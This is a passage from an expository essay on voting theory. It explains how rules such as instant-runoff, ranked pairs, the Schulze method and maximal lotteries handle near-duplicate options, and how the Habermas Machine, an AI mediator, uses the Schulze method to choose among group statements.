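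The published totals are enough to answer most of his question. The last count compared Lockwood's two ferns head-to-head, and the black fern won. For Red Peak to beat the black fern head-to-head, more than three quarters of the red fern's voters at the third count would have had to rank Red Peak above the black fern, even if none of the rest had ranked the black fern above Red Peak. Kanter's fern and the koru would each have needed about 65 percent of the ballots that supported neither it nor the black fern, again on the most favorable assumptions. In the October poll, the black fern did about twice as well against the existing flag as Red Peak or Kanter's fern, and it outperformed the koru by more. The black fern was very probably the Condorcet winner.

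### Other ways to eliminate options

A natural response is to keep the eliminations but choose better which option to remove. Freeman and colleagues study all rules that repeatedly score the options by their positions on the ballots and remove the one with the lowest score, which they call runoff scoring rules. Instant-runoff voting is the runoff scoring rule that counts only first places.

Coombs's rule instead removes the option with the most last places. Tideman tests it with 48 voters and five options, including two clones, *y* and *z*. Without *z*, *y* is last on 17 ballots and is eliminated first. When *z* is added, nine of those last places go to *z* and eight stay with *y*, so both clones survive the early rounds and *y* wins. A drafter could therefore protect an unpopular procedure by listing it twice.

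Baldwin's rule removes the option with the lowest Borda score in each round. In a four-voter example from Freeman and colleagues, *a* wins and *c* finishes last. After *a* gains a clone, *b* and *c* tie for the lowest score. If *b* is removed, *c* ties with *a* in the last round and could win.

These failures are not peculiar to the two rules. Freeman and colleagues prove that instant-runoff voting is the only runoff scoring rule that is independent of clones. They also show that it is the only rule, given some mild background conditions such as treating all voters and all options alike, with three properties:

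- **Independence of bottom alternatives.** Removing the option that finishes last leaves the order of the others unchanged.
- **Consistency at the bottom.** If two groups of voters, counted separately, have any last-placed options in common, then those options, and no others, finish last when the groups vote together.
- **Independence of clones.** Adding clones leaves the order of finish unchanged, if one looks only at the highest-placed clone.

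The runoff scoring rules are the only rules that satisfy the first two properties and the background conditions, and only one of them also satisfies independence of clones. Part of the proof resembles the researchers' argument against ordinary points systems, in which cloning a third option moves *c* down one position without moving *d*. In a runoff, this shift must determine which option is eliminated rather than which one wins, so the researchers add ballots that push *c* and *d* equally far below every other option.

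A different scoring system can't fix the second fault. Freeman and colleagues cite a 1973 proof by the mathematician John Smith that extra support can hurt an option under every runoff scoring rule. Baldwin's rule does fix the first fault, since it always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. But it is not independent of clones, and no runoff scoring rule has both properties.

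## An AI mediator that ranks similar statements with the Schulze method

Some voting rules, the best known being ranked pairs and the Schulze method, are independent of clones and also elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. They compare options in pairs and use the size of each majority, instead of eliminating options round by round. The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that writes statements for groups of people who disagree. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Schulze method into it so that very similar statements would not split the vote.

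### From five opinions to one statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The participants never talk to one another. Each member of a group, usually of five, spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process then has five steps:

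1. A language model receives all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements, each meant to express what the group has in common.
2. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16, given the opinion that person wrote.
3. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks one statement.
4. Repeating these steps produces several such winners. The participants rank them in person, and the Schulze method again picks one.
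5. The participants write critiques of that statement, the language model drafts revised versions, and the same two levels of voting select one of them.

The smaller model uses the same formula as RLHF to turn choices into scores, but it makes a separate prediction for each person. This preserves disagreement until the count, when the designers' openly chosen voting rule handles it. Conitzer and colleagues similarly propose combining a jury's rankings before fitting any rewards.

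### What the experiments found

The study had 5,734 participants in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, paying them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were not professionals, and this test left out the critiques.

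In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time. The groups also became less divided, with one side's lead over the other on a question growing by about eight percentage points. That lead did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people recruited to match the UK population.

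These results support the system as a whole but provide little evidence about the Schulze method itself. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. That finding covers the predicted rankings and the Schulze count together, so it doesn't show whether another voting rule would have done worse.

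### Sixteen drafts of one agreement

All 16 candidate statements come from the same model, which receives the same question and the same opinions each time. The statements differ mainly because the model chooses its words partly at random. The researchers also trained it to imitate statements that earlier participants had rated highly, which narrows the range. Five short opinions have a limited number of points in common, and this narrows the range further.

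The designers prevented the model from proposing exactly the same statement twice, but according to the 2026 follow-up, they added nothing to make the candidates diverse or representative. The statements that reach the participants may be even more alike than the candidates, since each has already won an election among the same predicted voters.

Voters may still rank similar texts far apart. But an assembly that asked a language model to draft idealization procedures could easily get ten versions of one procedure and a single version of another.

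### Two ways to resolve a cycle

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method need their special machinery only when majority preferences form a cycle. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, use an example with 12 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 4 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 3 | *c* | *a* | *b* |

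Option *b* beats *c* by nine votes to three, *a* beats *b* by eight to four, and *c* beats *a* by seven to five. The margins are 6, 4 and 2. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers another option.

Tideman introduced ranked pairs in the paper that defined clones. The method goes through the pairwise results from the largest margin to the smallest, locking in each one unless it contradicts those already locked in. Here it locks in *b* above *c*, then *a* above *b*. These results put *a* above *c*, so the method skips *c*'s narrow win over *a*. The final order is *a*, *b*, *c*, and *a* wins.

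The Schulze method looks for chains of wins. If *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, there is a chain from *x* to *z*, even if *z* beats *x* directly. A chain is only as strong as the smallest margin in it. For each pair of options, Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, defines the strength *S* as

$$S_{x,y}=\max_{\text{chains from }x\text{ to }y}\;\;\min_{\text{links in the chain}}\;\text{margin}$$

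The winner is an option *x* for which $S_{x,y}\ge S_{y,x}$ against every other option *y*. In the example, the strongest chains are:

| Pair | Chain in one direction | Strength | Chain in the other direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | *a*, *b* | 4 | *b*, *c*, *a* | 2 |
| *a* and *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* | 4 | *c*, *a* | 2 |
| *b* and *c* | *b*, *c* | 6 | *c*, *a*, *b* | 2 |

Option *a* has the stronger chain against both rivals, so it wins here too.

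Ranked pairs and the Schulze method always agree when there are three options and no equal margins, but they can differ when there are four. Suppose *a* beats *b* by 12, *b* beats *c* by 10, *d* beats *c* by 8, *c* beats *a* by 6, *a* beats *d* by 4, and *b* beats *d* by 2. Ranked pairs skips only *c*'s win over *a*, and elects *a*. The Schulze method elects *d*, because the chain from *d* through *c* to *a* has strength 6, while *a*'s strongest chain to *d* has strength 4. Independence of clones does not determine which winner is better.

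### Splitting the winner

Berker and colleagues then split *a* into two versions:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *b* | *c* |
| 2 | *a*₂ | *a*₁ | *b* | *c* |
| 4 | *b* | *c* | *a*₂ | *a*₁ |
| 3 | *c* | *a*₂ | *a*₁ | *b* |

Under plurality, *a* won the original election with five votes. Now *b* wins with four, because *a*₁ has three and *a*₂ has two.

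Ranked pairs and the Schulze method both elect *a*₂, which nine of the 12 voters prefer to *a*₁. Every voter ranks the two versions on the same side of *b* and on the same side of *c*, so both versions beat *b* by 4 and lose to *c* by 2, as *a* did. The only new margin is *a*₂'s win over *a*₁ by 6.

Ranked pairs skips *c*'s win over each version of *a*, just as it skipped *c*'s win over *a*, because each version is already above *b*, and *b* is above *c*. The margin of 6 between the two versions ties for the largest in the election, but it affects only their order.

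Under the Schulze method, a chain might pass through both versions of *a*, for example from *c* to *a*₂ to *a*₁ to *b*. But *a*₂ beats *b* by as much as *a*₁ does, so the chain can go straight from *a*₂ to *b*. Leaving out a link never weakens a chain. So the strongest chains between *b* and *c* are as strong as before, as are those between either version of *a* and the other options. The same argument works for any number of clones.

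### Pairwise comparison is not enough

Not every rule based on head-to-head results resists clones. Copeland's method suffers crowding because it counts the results that a clone repeats. On the original 12 ballots, it ties all three options. After the split, *a*₂ and *c* tie for first place, and *b* no longer ties for first. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method depend instead on the sizes of the results, which repetition does not change.

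Using the sizes of defeats isn't enough either. Maximin, which Tideman calls minimax, judges each option by its worst defeat. It can handle two clones, because at least one of them doesn't lose to the other and so keeps the same worst defeat, while the outside options suffer the same defeats twice. But with three clones, each can lose badly to another.

Tideman gives an example with 27 voters, in which *w*, *x* and *y* are clones:

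| Option | Worst defeat | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | by *y* | 5 |
| *x* | by *w* | 9 |
| *y* | by *x* | 13 |
| *z* | by *w*, *x* and *y* equally | 3 |

Maximin elects *z*, although 15 of the 27 voters rank it last and it loses to every other option. If *w* had not been on the ballot, *x* would have won. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method both elect *w*, because *z* beats no other option and so has no chain of pairwise wins to any of the clones.

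Maximin is vulnerable to clones because it compares the clones' defeats by one another with *z*'s defeats by the clones. Tideman concluded that a rule is independent of clones only if the size of the majorities within a clone set does not affect whether a clone or an outside option wins.

He also tried applying maximin only to the smallest group of options that no option outside the group beats. This excludes *z* in the example above, but he found another election in which it still fails. In that election, each of three clones narrowly beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* narrowly beats each clone, so all five options remain in the group and maximin elects *y*. Removing one of the clones makes another clone win. Declaring every option in the group a winner would be independent of clones, but the 12-voter election would then end in a three-way tie.

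### How equal margins broke ranked pairs

Ranked pairs takes the margins in order, but some may be equal. Tideman originally treated an option as a joint winner if it came first under any order of the equal margins. He proved that the rule was independent of clones when margins were equal only because of clones and no pair tied, and he conjectured that this held in all cases.

*Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) gives a counterexample with nine voters and seven options, two of which, *b* and *b*′, are clones. Ten pairs of options have a margin of 3. Option *a* can win only when *b*′ is on the ballot.

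For *a* to win, the count must skip its losses to *f* (by 3) and to *c* (by 1). It skips the loss to *f* only if it first locks in a chain from *a* through *d*, *e* and *b* to *f*, which puts *b* near the bottom of the order. It skips the loss to *c* only if *b* is between *a* and *c*, near the top. *b* can't fill both positions unless it has a clone, *b*′, to take one of them. The final order is then *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *b*′, *f*, which separates two options that every voter ranked together.

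This outcome depends on the count treating the clones inconsistently when margins are equal. It processes *b* against *d* before *b*′ against *d*, but *b*′ against *e* before *b* against *e*. Zavist and Tideman repaired the rule by taking the order of equal margins from one voter's ranking. Pairs that include the voter's favorite option go first, in the order the voter ranks the other option. The remaining pairs that include the voter's second choice go next, and so on. If two options tie head-to-head, the same ranking decides which one counts as the winner.

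With this tie-break, an option that goes first in one comparison goes first in all of them, and no outside option can come between two clones. The authors prove that the repaired rule is completely independent of clones. In their example, if the voter who ranks the options *a*, *b*′, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* breaks the ties, *e* wins whether or not *b*′ is on the ballot.

Equal margins, which would be rare in a national vote, are unavoidable when five people rank sixteen statements. If nobody ranks two statements as equal, every margin is 1, 3 or 5. Sixteen statements form 120 pairs, so at least 40 pairs must have the same margin. Under the Schulze method, equal margins can leave several statements tied for first place. A small assembly voting on idealization procedures would need to choose a tie-breaking rule in advance. Tideman's rule, which breaks ties using a randomly chosen voter's ranking,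 would avoid rewarding copies.

### The hundred voters again

The invented electorate's majority preferences contain no cycles, so ranked pairs and the Schulze method both elect A1, the Condorcet winner, on the menu with two versions of A. Ranked pairs locks in all six pairwise results and produces the order A1, A2, B, C. Under the Schulze method, A1 has a chain of majority wins to every other option, and no option has a chain back to A1. On the same ballots, plurality elected B and instant-runoff voting elected A2.

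The slightly worse copies that made B win under the Borda count also don't help it under the Schulze method. A beats B and every copy of B by 30. All 100 voters prefer B to B′, but that doesn't affect A's result.

Both rules also elect C, the compromise option, in the electorate where instant-runoff voting eliminated it first. Under ranked pairs, as Tideman notes, moving an option up a ballot can never make it lose, whereas it can under instant-runoff voting. Under both rules, however, an extra voter can make the result worse for like-minded voters, a flaw Moulin identified in every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner.

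### Can a majority override everyone else?

The main criticism of using the Schulze method in the Habermas Machine is that it gives majorities too much power. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz et al., 2026) gives an example in which a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the insulting one wins. The number of neutral statements makes no difference, because the Schulze method is independent of clones.

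Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the machine gave to minorities by comparing the texts of the opinions and the statements. On average, minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group, and their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the critiques. Chooi and colleagues object that this is only an average, and that a claim to have found common ground requires a guarantee for every group.

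The insulting statement would also win against a single neutral alternative, so the example is mostly an objection to majority rule. It bears on clones because the critics think the number of similar statements carries information. If a model produces an insult once in a hundred attempts, they take its rarity as a sign that it is a fringe position. That may be reasonable when the statements are random samples from a model that nobody is trying to steer. But when someone with a stake in the result writes the options, the number of similar versions reflects only how many that person chose to include.

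The proposed replacement is Moulin's proportional veto core, the set of options that no group of voters can block. A group can block an option if its members all prefer a large enough share of the menu to it, and larger groups need a smaller share. A group with 30 percent of the voters must agree on more than 70 percent of the menu, while a group with 80 percent must agree on more than 20 percent. In the example with the insult, any group with more than 1 percent of the voters could block the insult by preferring all 99 neutral statements.

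If every option on the menu counts equally, however, the core is easy to manipulate with clones. The 100 invented voters show this, assuming that everyone ranks the versions of B in the same order:

| Menu | Options that no group can block |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and B |
| A1, A2, B, C | A1 and A2 |
| A, four versions of B, C | The best version of B |

On the original menu, the 65 voters who prefer A to B cannot block B, because they would have to prefer more than 35 percent of the menu to it, and A is only a third. If the drafter splits A into two versions, these make up half the menu, and the 65 voters can block B. If the drafter instead lists four versions of B, these make up two thirds of the menu, which is more than the 65 percent that the 35 voters who rank B first need to block A. Only the best version of B is then left unblocked, although 65 voters still prefer A to it.

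Chooi and colleagues avoid this by measuring the shares against a fixed distribution of possible statements, such as everything a given language model might write, instead of counting the entries on a menu, so extra copies have no effect. They accept that someone must choose the distribution carefully, much as someone must choose MacAskill's sizes for options, and that voters must find it broadly acceptable. A neutral language model might be an acceptable source for statements about the voting age. For idealization procedures, using a model would make each kind of procedure's share of the menu depend on how often the model tends to produce that kind.

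The critics tested several rules on preferences that ChatGPT simulated for invented people, and found that both plurality and the Schulze method could choose statements far outside the core. These simulations show that the difference can arise in text data, but not how often it would arise among real participants. Tessler and colleagues are open to other rules, and note that the aggregation step could be changed to give minorities more influence.

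### Ballots that a model fills in

Replacing the voting rule would not fix errors in the ballots. Participants never see most of the statements, because the first vote uses predicted rankings. Tessler and colleagues point out that if the predictions are less accurate for people who express themselves unusually, the count will represent those people less well. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. *Habermolt* (2026) instead reduces participants' involvement by having AI representatives deliberate for them, on the grounds that the Habermas Machine still requires everyone to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

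Other critics question what such a system is for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and Palomo Hernández's argument that choosing an aggregation method already means taking a view of what deliberation should achieve. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think these systems can help groups understand their own views, but warn against letting the systems make binding decisions.

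That warning applies more strongly to a vote on idealization procedures, because an AI system would act on the result. But the Schulze method does not require predicted ballots. People could rank the procedures themselves, as participants do in the machine's second vote, with the same protection against clones.

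## Voting over drafts of a text and which version wins

In the Habermas Machine, only a language model writes the candidate statements, but when an organization votes on drafts of its guiding principles, any member may be able to copy a draft, change one sentence and submit it as a new option. Berker and colleagues use this case to argue that independence of clones may not be enough. It stops copies from changing which group of similar drafts wins, but the organization still has to adopt one draft from that group, and its members may care a lot about the sentence that differs.

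With the 100 invented voters, instant-runoff voting elects A1 if the menu has A1, B and C. A drafter who wants 100 years of reflection instead of 50 can change the result by adding A2, which then wins even though most voters prefer A1 to A2.

### The best member of the best clone set

Laffond, Lainé and Laslier (1996), in *Composition-consistent tournament solutions and social choice functions*, introduced a requirement that also covers the choice within a group. They apparently did not know Tideman's work, although their definition of similar options on ranked ballots is equivalent to his. Their requirement, composition consistency, compares the result of a voting rule with the result of a two-step vote:

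1. Divide the menu into clone sets, counting any option without clones as a set of its own. Replace each set with a single entry on every ballot, and apply the rule to find the winning set.
2. Apply the same rule to the members of the winning set alone, using everyone's ballots.

A rule is composition-consistent if it always elects the same option in a single vote as in this two-step vote, no matter how the menu is divided into clone sets.

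Any such rule is also independent of clones. The ballots in the first step rank only the sets, so adding or removing a copy leaves the ballots unchanged, and the same set wins. If the single vote always agrees with the two-step vote, copies can't change the winning set in the single vote either.

The reverse is not true, and instant-runoff voting is a counterexample. In the 12-voter election with two versions of *a*, instant-runoff eliminates *a*₂, then *c*, and elects *a*₁ by eight votes to four. In the two-step vote, *a* wins as a set, and *a*₂ then beats *a*₁ by nine votes to three.

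### Rules that pass and rules that fail

The Schulze method elects *a*₂ in that election, but it fails in another example from Berker and colleagues, with 15 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | *b* | *c* | *a* | *d* |
| 5 | *d* | *c* | *b* | *a* |
| 2 | *a* | *d* | *b* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *d* | *c* | *b* |

Options *b* and *c* are clones, and *b* beats *c* by eight votes to seven. Both beat *a* by 7 votes, *a* beats *d* by 5, and *d* beats both clones by 3. A chain of strength 3 therefore runs from *b* through *a* and *d* to *c*, and an equally strong one runs from *c* back to *b*. Both chains are stronger than *b*'s direct win over *c*, which has a margin of 1, so *b* and *c* tie for first place.

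Even if 15 million people voted in the same proportions, so that *b* beat *c* head-to-head by a million votes, the two would still tie. But the Schulze method can only tie a less popular version with a more popular one, not put it ahead, because chains through outside options are always equally strong in both directions between two clones. Such ties happen only when the winning clone set is part of a cycle.

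Split Cycle, a rule devised by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, also ties *b* and *c*. It finds every cycle of majority wins, discards the smallest win in each, and elects the options that have no defeats left. It discards *b*'s win over *c* because that is the smallest win in the cycle where *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *a*, *a* beats *d*, and *d* beats *b*.

Ranked pairs elects *b* alone, since *b*'s narrow win over *c* contradicts nothing that the rule has already locked in. Berker and colleagues prove that ranked pairs is composition-consistent if it breaks ties between equal margins using one fixed voter's ranking, as in the repair by Zavist and Tideman. This gives that voter more power than the others, especially in a small group, where equal margins are common.

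The researchers considered two ways to treat voters equally again. One declares an option a joint winner if it would win with any of the voters as tie-breaker. The other picks the tie-breaking voter at random. Both lose composition consistency. For example, if one of two voters ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c* and the other ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, each voter's favorite wins when that voter breaks the ties, so *b* never wins. But *b* should share the win, because *a* and *b* are clones that tie with *c* as a set and tie with each other.

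One version of the uncovered set, a method related to the one Tarsney proposed for moral theories, is composition-consistent and treats voters equally. But it produces a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner. Berker and colleagues prove that a rule that ranks all the options, instead of just choosing a winner, cannot both treat voters equally and be composition-consistent.

### Finding the clone sets from the ballots

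Berker and colleagues also found a way to make any neutral voting rule (one that treats all options alike) composition-consistent. Their algorithm finds the clone sets in the ballots and arranges them in a tree, with smaller sets inside larger ones. It uses the original rule to choose among the largest sets, then among the sets inside the winning one, and so on until only one option is left.

With instant-runoff voting as the original rule, the menu with two versions of A needs three rounds:

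| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 and B against C | 80 to 20 |
| A1 and A2 against B | 65 to 35 |
| A1 against A2 | 58 to 42 |

A1 wins, whereas ordinary instant-runoff voting elects A2. Each round has only two options, so plurality and the Borda count would also elect A1 if transformed in the same way. There is a round against C because A1, A2 and B together also form a clone set.

A menu needs special treatment if, for example, its options are 50, 100, 150 and 200 years of reflection and every voter ranks them either from shortest to longest or the reverse. Any run of neighboring lengths is then a clone set, so many of the sets overlap. The computer applies the rule to just two neighboring options, and 50 years wins if the majority prefers the shorter one, while 200 years wins if it prefers the longer.

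The transformed rule keeps any of these properties that the original has: treating voters equally, always choosing a single winner, electing a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, and being fast to compute. But the transformation can break monotonicity, the guarantee that moving the winning option up a ballot never makes that option lose.

This can happen in the electorate where instant-runoff voting eliminated the compromise, C, too early. In that electorate, 39 voters rank the options A, C, B, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 26 rank them C, A, B. A and C are next to each other on every ballot, so the transformed rule first compares the pair with B, which loses by 65 to 35, and then elects C over A by 61 to 39. But if one of B's supporters moves C from second place to first, C loses. That ballot now reads C, B, A, so A and C are no longer clones. Since there are no other clone sets, the count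 goes back to ordinary instant-runoff voting, which eliminates C and elects A.

Instant-runoff voting already has this fault, but the transformation can also introduce it into rules that lack it. Berker and colleagues give an example with plurality and 11 voters, eight of whom rank three clones above a rival. The transformed rule elects one of the clones. If a supporter of the rival moves the winning clone to first place but leaves the other two below the rival, the three no longer form a clone set and another of them wins. An extra voter who submits the same ballot has the same effect, and so gets a worse result than by abstaining. In another example, adding a draft that loses to every other draft breaks up a clone set and changes the result of the transformed Schulze method.

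Berker and colleagues show that the transformed rule avoids these problems as long as the changes leave the clone sets intact. They reason that clone sets reflect where the options lie in some shared space, so realistic changes should not break them up. This is less reassuring for a large vote, where a single unusual ballot is enough to break up a clone set.

### Printing the families on the ballot

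An organization could instead print the families of drafts on the ballot and have members choose a family, then a version within the winning family. This is much easier to explain than a tree of clone sets. Berker and colleagues note that the two-stage vote has the same result as a single vote if the families really are clone sets and the rule is composition-consistent. If the rule is only independent of clones, using two stages can change which version wins, as it does with instant-runoff voting on the invented ballots.

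All members should be able to vote in the second stage, as composition consistency assumes. A1 leads by only 23 to 22 among the 45 voters who put some version of A first, so one person switching sides would change the winner. Among all 100 voters, A1 leads by 58 to 42.

The difficulty is that someone has to define the families before anyone votes. Suppose each member marks one family in the first stage, choosing the one that contains their favorite draft:

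| Families | First-stage votes | Second stage | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2; B; C | 45, 35, 20 | A1 beats A2 by 58 to 42 | A1 |
| A1; A2; B; C | 23, 22, 35, 20 | – | B |
| A1; A2 and B; C | 23, 57, 20 | A2 beats B by 65 to 35 | A2 |

With the same voters and the same four drafts, the drafter can make any of three drafts win by grouping them differently. Each grouping has a plausible justification. A drafter could list A1 and A2 as separate proposals because one lasts twice as long as the other, or combine A2 with B under the heading "long reflection". If members ranked the families and the first stage used instant-runoff voting, B would no longer win with the second grouping, but A2 would win instead of A1.

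Families can also split after the organizers define them. Berker and colleagues describe the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, in which Joe Dunne narrowly beat Peter Zimmerman in the Republican primary and Zimmerman then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923, although the two Republicans together had about 60 percent. An organization that chooses the best version of each family before the main vote similarly has to stop the author of a losing version from resubmitting it as a new family.

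### Leaving the choice to chance

A lottery can also limit the influence of copies. The simplest one, which voting theorists call random dictatorship, draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. With the invented voters, A has a 45 percent chance of winning, B has 35 percent and C has 20 percent. After the drafter splits A, A1 has 23 percent and A2 has 22 percent, so together they have the same chance A had, and the chances of B and C don't change. Voters also have no reason to misreport their rankings, because a ballot matters only if the organizers draw it, and then its first choice wins.

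Random dictatorship is therefore independent of clones, but it is not composition-consistent, because it divides a family's chances according to first places alone. A maximal lottery also takes account of how the other voters rank the versions. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes it as the solution to a game in which two players each pick an option, and the player whose option wins head-to-head gains the pairwise margin from the other. The lottery at least breaks even, on average, against anything the opponent picks:

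$$\sum_x p(x)\cdot\text{margin}(x,y)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every option }y$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of option *x*, and the margin is negative if *x* loses to *y*. The table compares the two lotteries in the 12-voter election, before and after *a* becomes two versions:

| Option | Random dictatorship, before | After | Maximal lottery, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 42% | – | 50% | – |
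| *a*₁ | – | 25% | – | 0% |
| *a*₂ | – | 17% | – | 50% |
| *b* | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| *c* | 25% | 25% | 33% | 33% |

Random dictatorship gives *a*₁ a higher chance of winning than *a*₂, although nine of the 12 voters prefer *a*₂. The maximal lottery gives all of *a*'s probability to *a*₂.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that, under mild conditions, maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies both composition consistency and population consistency. Population consistency means that if two separate groups of voters would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Together, the two properties prevent an organizer from gaining by adding variants of an option or by dividing the voters into separate electorates.

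No method that avoids lotteries can satisfy both properties. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) shows that this remains true for ordinary elections with finitely many voters, even when requiring only independence of clones instead of composition consistency.

The obvious objection is that important decisions should not depend on luck. Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would see a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of democracy, but note that ancient Athens chose officials by lot. They think lotteries suit decisions a group makes repeatedly, such as where to have lunch, because luck evens out over time. A vote on idealization procedures might happen only once. Under random dictatorship, C would have a one in five chance of governing an AI system's behavior, although 80 of the 100 voters rank it last.

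Maximal lotteries are easier to defend because they involve no randomness when there is a Condorcet winner. On the menu with two versions of A, A1 wins with certainty. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most political elections have a Condorcet winner, but this becomes less likely as the menu grows. In one set of simulations with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the time with three options and 59 percent with 50. A menu with 80 versions of one procedure might therefore often need a random draw. If the versions were exact clones, the draw could decide which version wins, but it would add no uncertainty about which kind of procedure wins.

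### Why an author might withdraw a draft

Authors can also influence the result by choosing whether to submit a draft. In the electorate where C is the compromise, A wins under ordinary instant-runoff voting, but C wins if B is withdrawn. B's supporters all prefer C to A, so if B's author shares their preferences, the author gains by withdrawing B.

In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) study voting rules that elect a candidate whenever all voters rank it first. They prove that, unless one voter dictates the result, every such rule sometimes lets a candidate who can't win change the outcome by entering or leaving the race. In *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, Eraslan and McLennan extend the analysis of withdrawals to elections with several joint winners and to voters who rank some candidates as equal.

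People have strategically added candidates to real elections. Elkind and colleagues cite a 2010 newspaper report about a Republican operative who recruited homeless people to run as Green Party candidates and freely admitted that they might take votes from the Democrats.

Berker and colleagues show that independence of clones solves the withdrawal problem if authors care only about how close the winner is to their own draft. They define the distance between two drafts as the size of the smallest clone set containing both, minus one. On the menu with two versions of A, A1 is at distance 1 from A2, 2 from B and 3 from C, so A1's author ranks A1 first, then A2, B and C.

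Under plurality, B wins on this menu, so A2's author should withdraw it to let A1 win. Under a rule that is independent of clones, no author with such preferences can gain by withdrawing, whatever the other authors do.

This does not contradict the theorem, because Berker and colleagues restrict the preferences that authors can have. In the electorate with the compromise, the only clone set that contains B and another option is the whole menu, so B is equally far from A and C. B's author should therefore have no preference between A and C, and so no reason to withdraw. But all 35 of B's supporters prefer C to A, and B's author may well agree with them. Berker and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If every voter ranks two extremists from opposite sides in the last two places, the two are clones, although they would hardly welcome each other's victory.

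### Protection that people can see

Even if withdrawing a draft never helps, its author may not know that. The economist Shengwu Li calls a choice "obviously dominant" if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative. People can recognize such a choice without predicting what others will do.

Instant-runoff voting does not offer this reassurance. Berker and colleagues consider *a*₁'s author in the 12-voter election. If *a*₁ stays in and *b*'s author withdraws, *c* wins with seven first places. If *a*₁ leaves and all the other drafts stay, *a*₂ wins. For any fixed set of rival drafts, staying in is at least as good as leaving, but the author might conclude that withdrawing is safer by comparing these two outcomes, which involve different sets of rivals.

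Under a composition-consistent rule, the organizers can make it clear to authors that withdrawing won't help them by asking later in the process. Members first rank all the drafts. The count then works down through the clone sets, and the organizers ask each author whether they want to withdraw only when it reaches the smallest clone set that contains their draft. That set has already beaten its rivals by then, so an author who stays in will see either their own draft or another draft from the same set win, and can't expect a better result by withdrawing.

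When the organizers ask an author, they can also promise that if the draft stays in, the winner will come from that draft's smallest clone set. The author can check this promise against the published result without trusting the organizers or understanding the voting rule. This matters when authors suspect that the organizers might manipulate the vote.

Li's work suggests that people benefit from such a guarantee only if they believe it. Berker and colleagues think this may help explain why major US parties still hold primaries for the few elections that use instant-runoff voting, where several candidates from one party could run without splitting its vote. Candidates may fear hurting their party, or expect supporters to blame them if it loses. The researchers also mention that limited campaign budgets give parties a more practical reason to unite behind one candidate.

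## How voting rules behave when duplicates are imperfect

The guarantees for instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and the Schulze method no longer apply if even one voter ranks another option between two versions. Delemazure studies how much protection remains when most, but not all, voters rank the two versions next to each other.

### Two measures of closeness

The first measure, α, is the share of voters who do not rank the two options next to each other. The second, β, is the average number of other options that voters put between them. This is also the average number of swaps of neighboring options that a ballot would need to bring the pair together. With *n* voters, and $\sigma_i(x)$ for the position of *x* on voter *i*'s ballot, the measures are

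$$\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{i:|\sigma_i(x)-\sigma_i(y)|>1\}\bigr| \qquad\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\bigl(|\sigma_i(x)-\sigma_i(y)|-1\bigr)$$

α and β are both zero for perfect clones, but which of two imperfect pairs is closer can depend on the measure. Suppose that, on a menu of ten, 70 percent of voters rank one pair next to each other, and the remaining 30 percent rank one option first and the other last. Then α is 0.3 and β is 2.4. If 60 percent rank a second pair next to each other and the rest put just one option in between, α and β are both 0.4. The first pair is closer by α, but the second is much closer by β.

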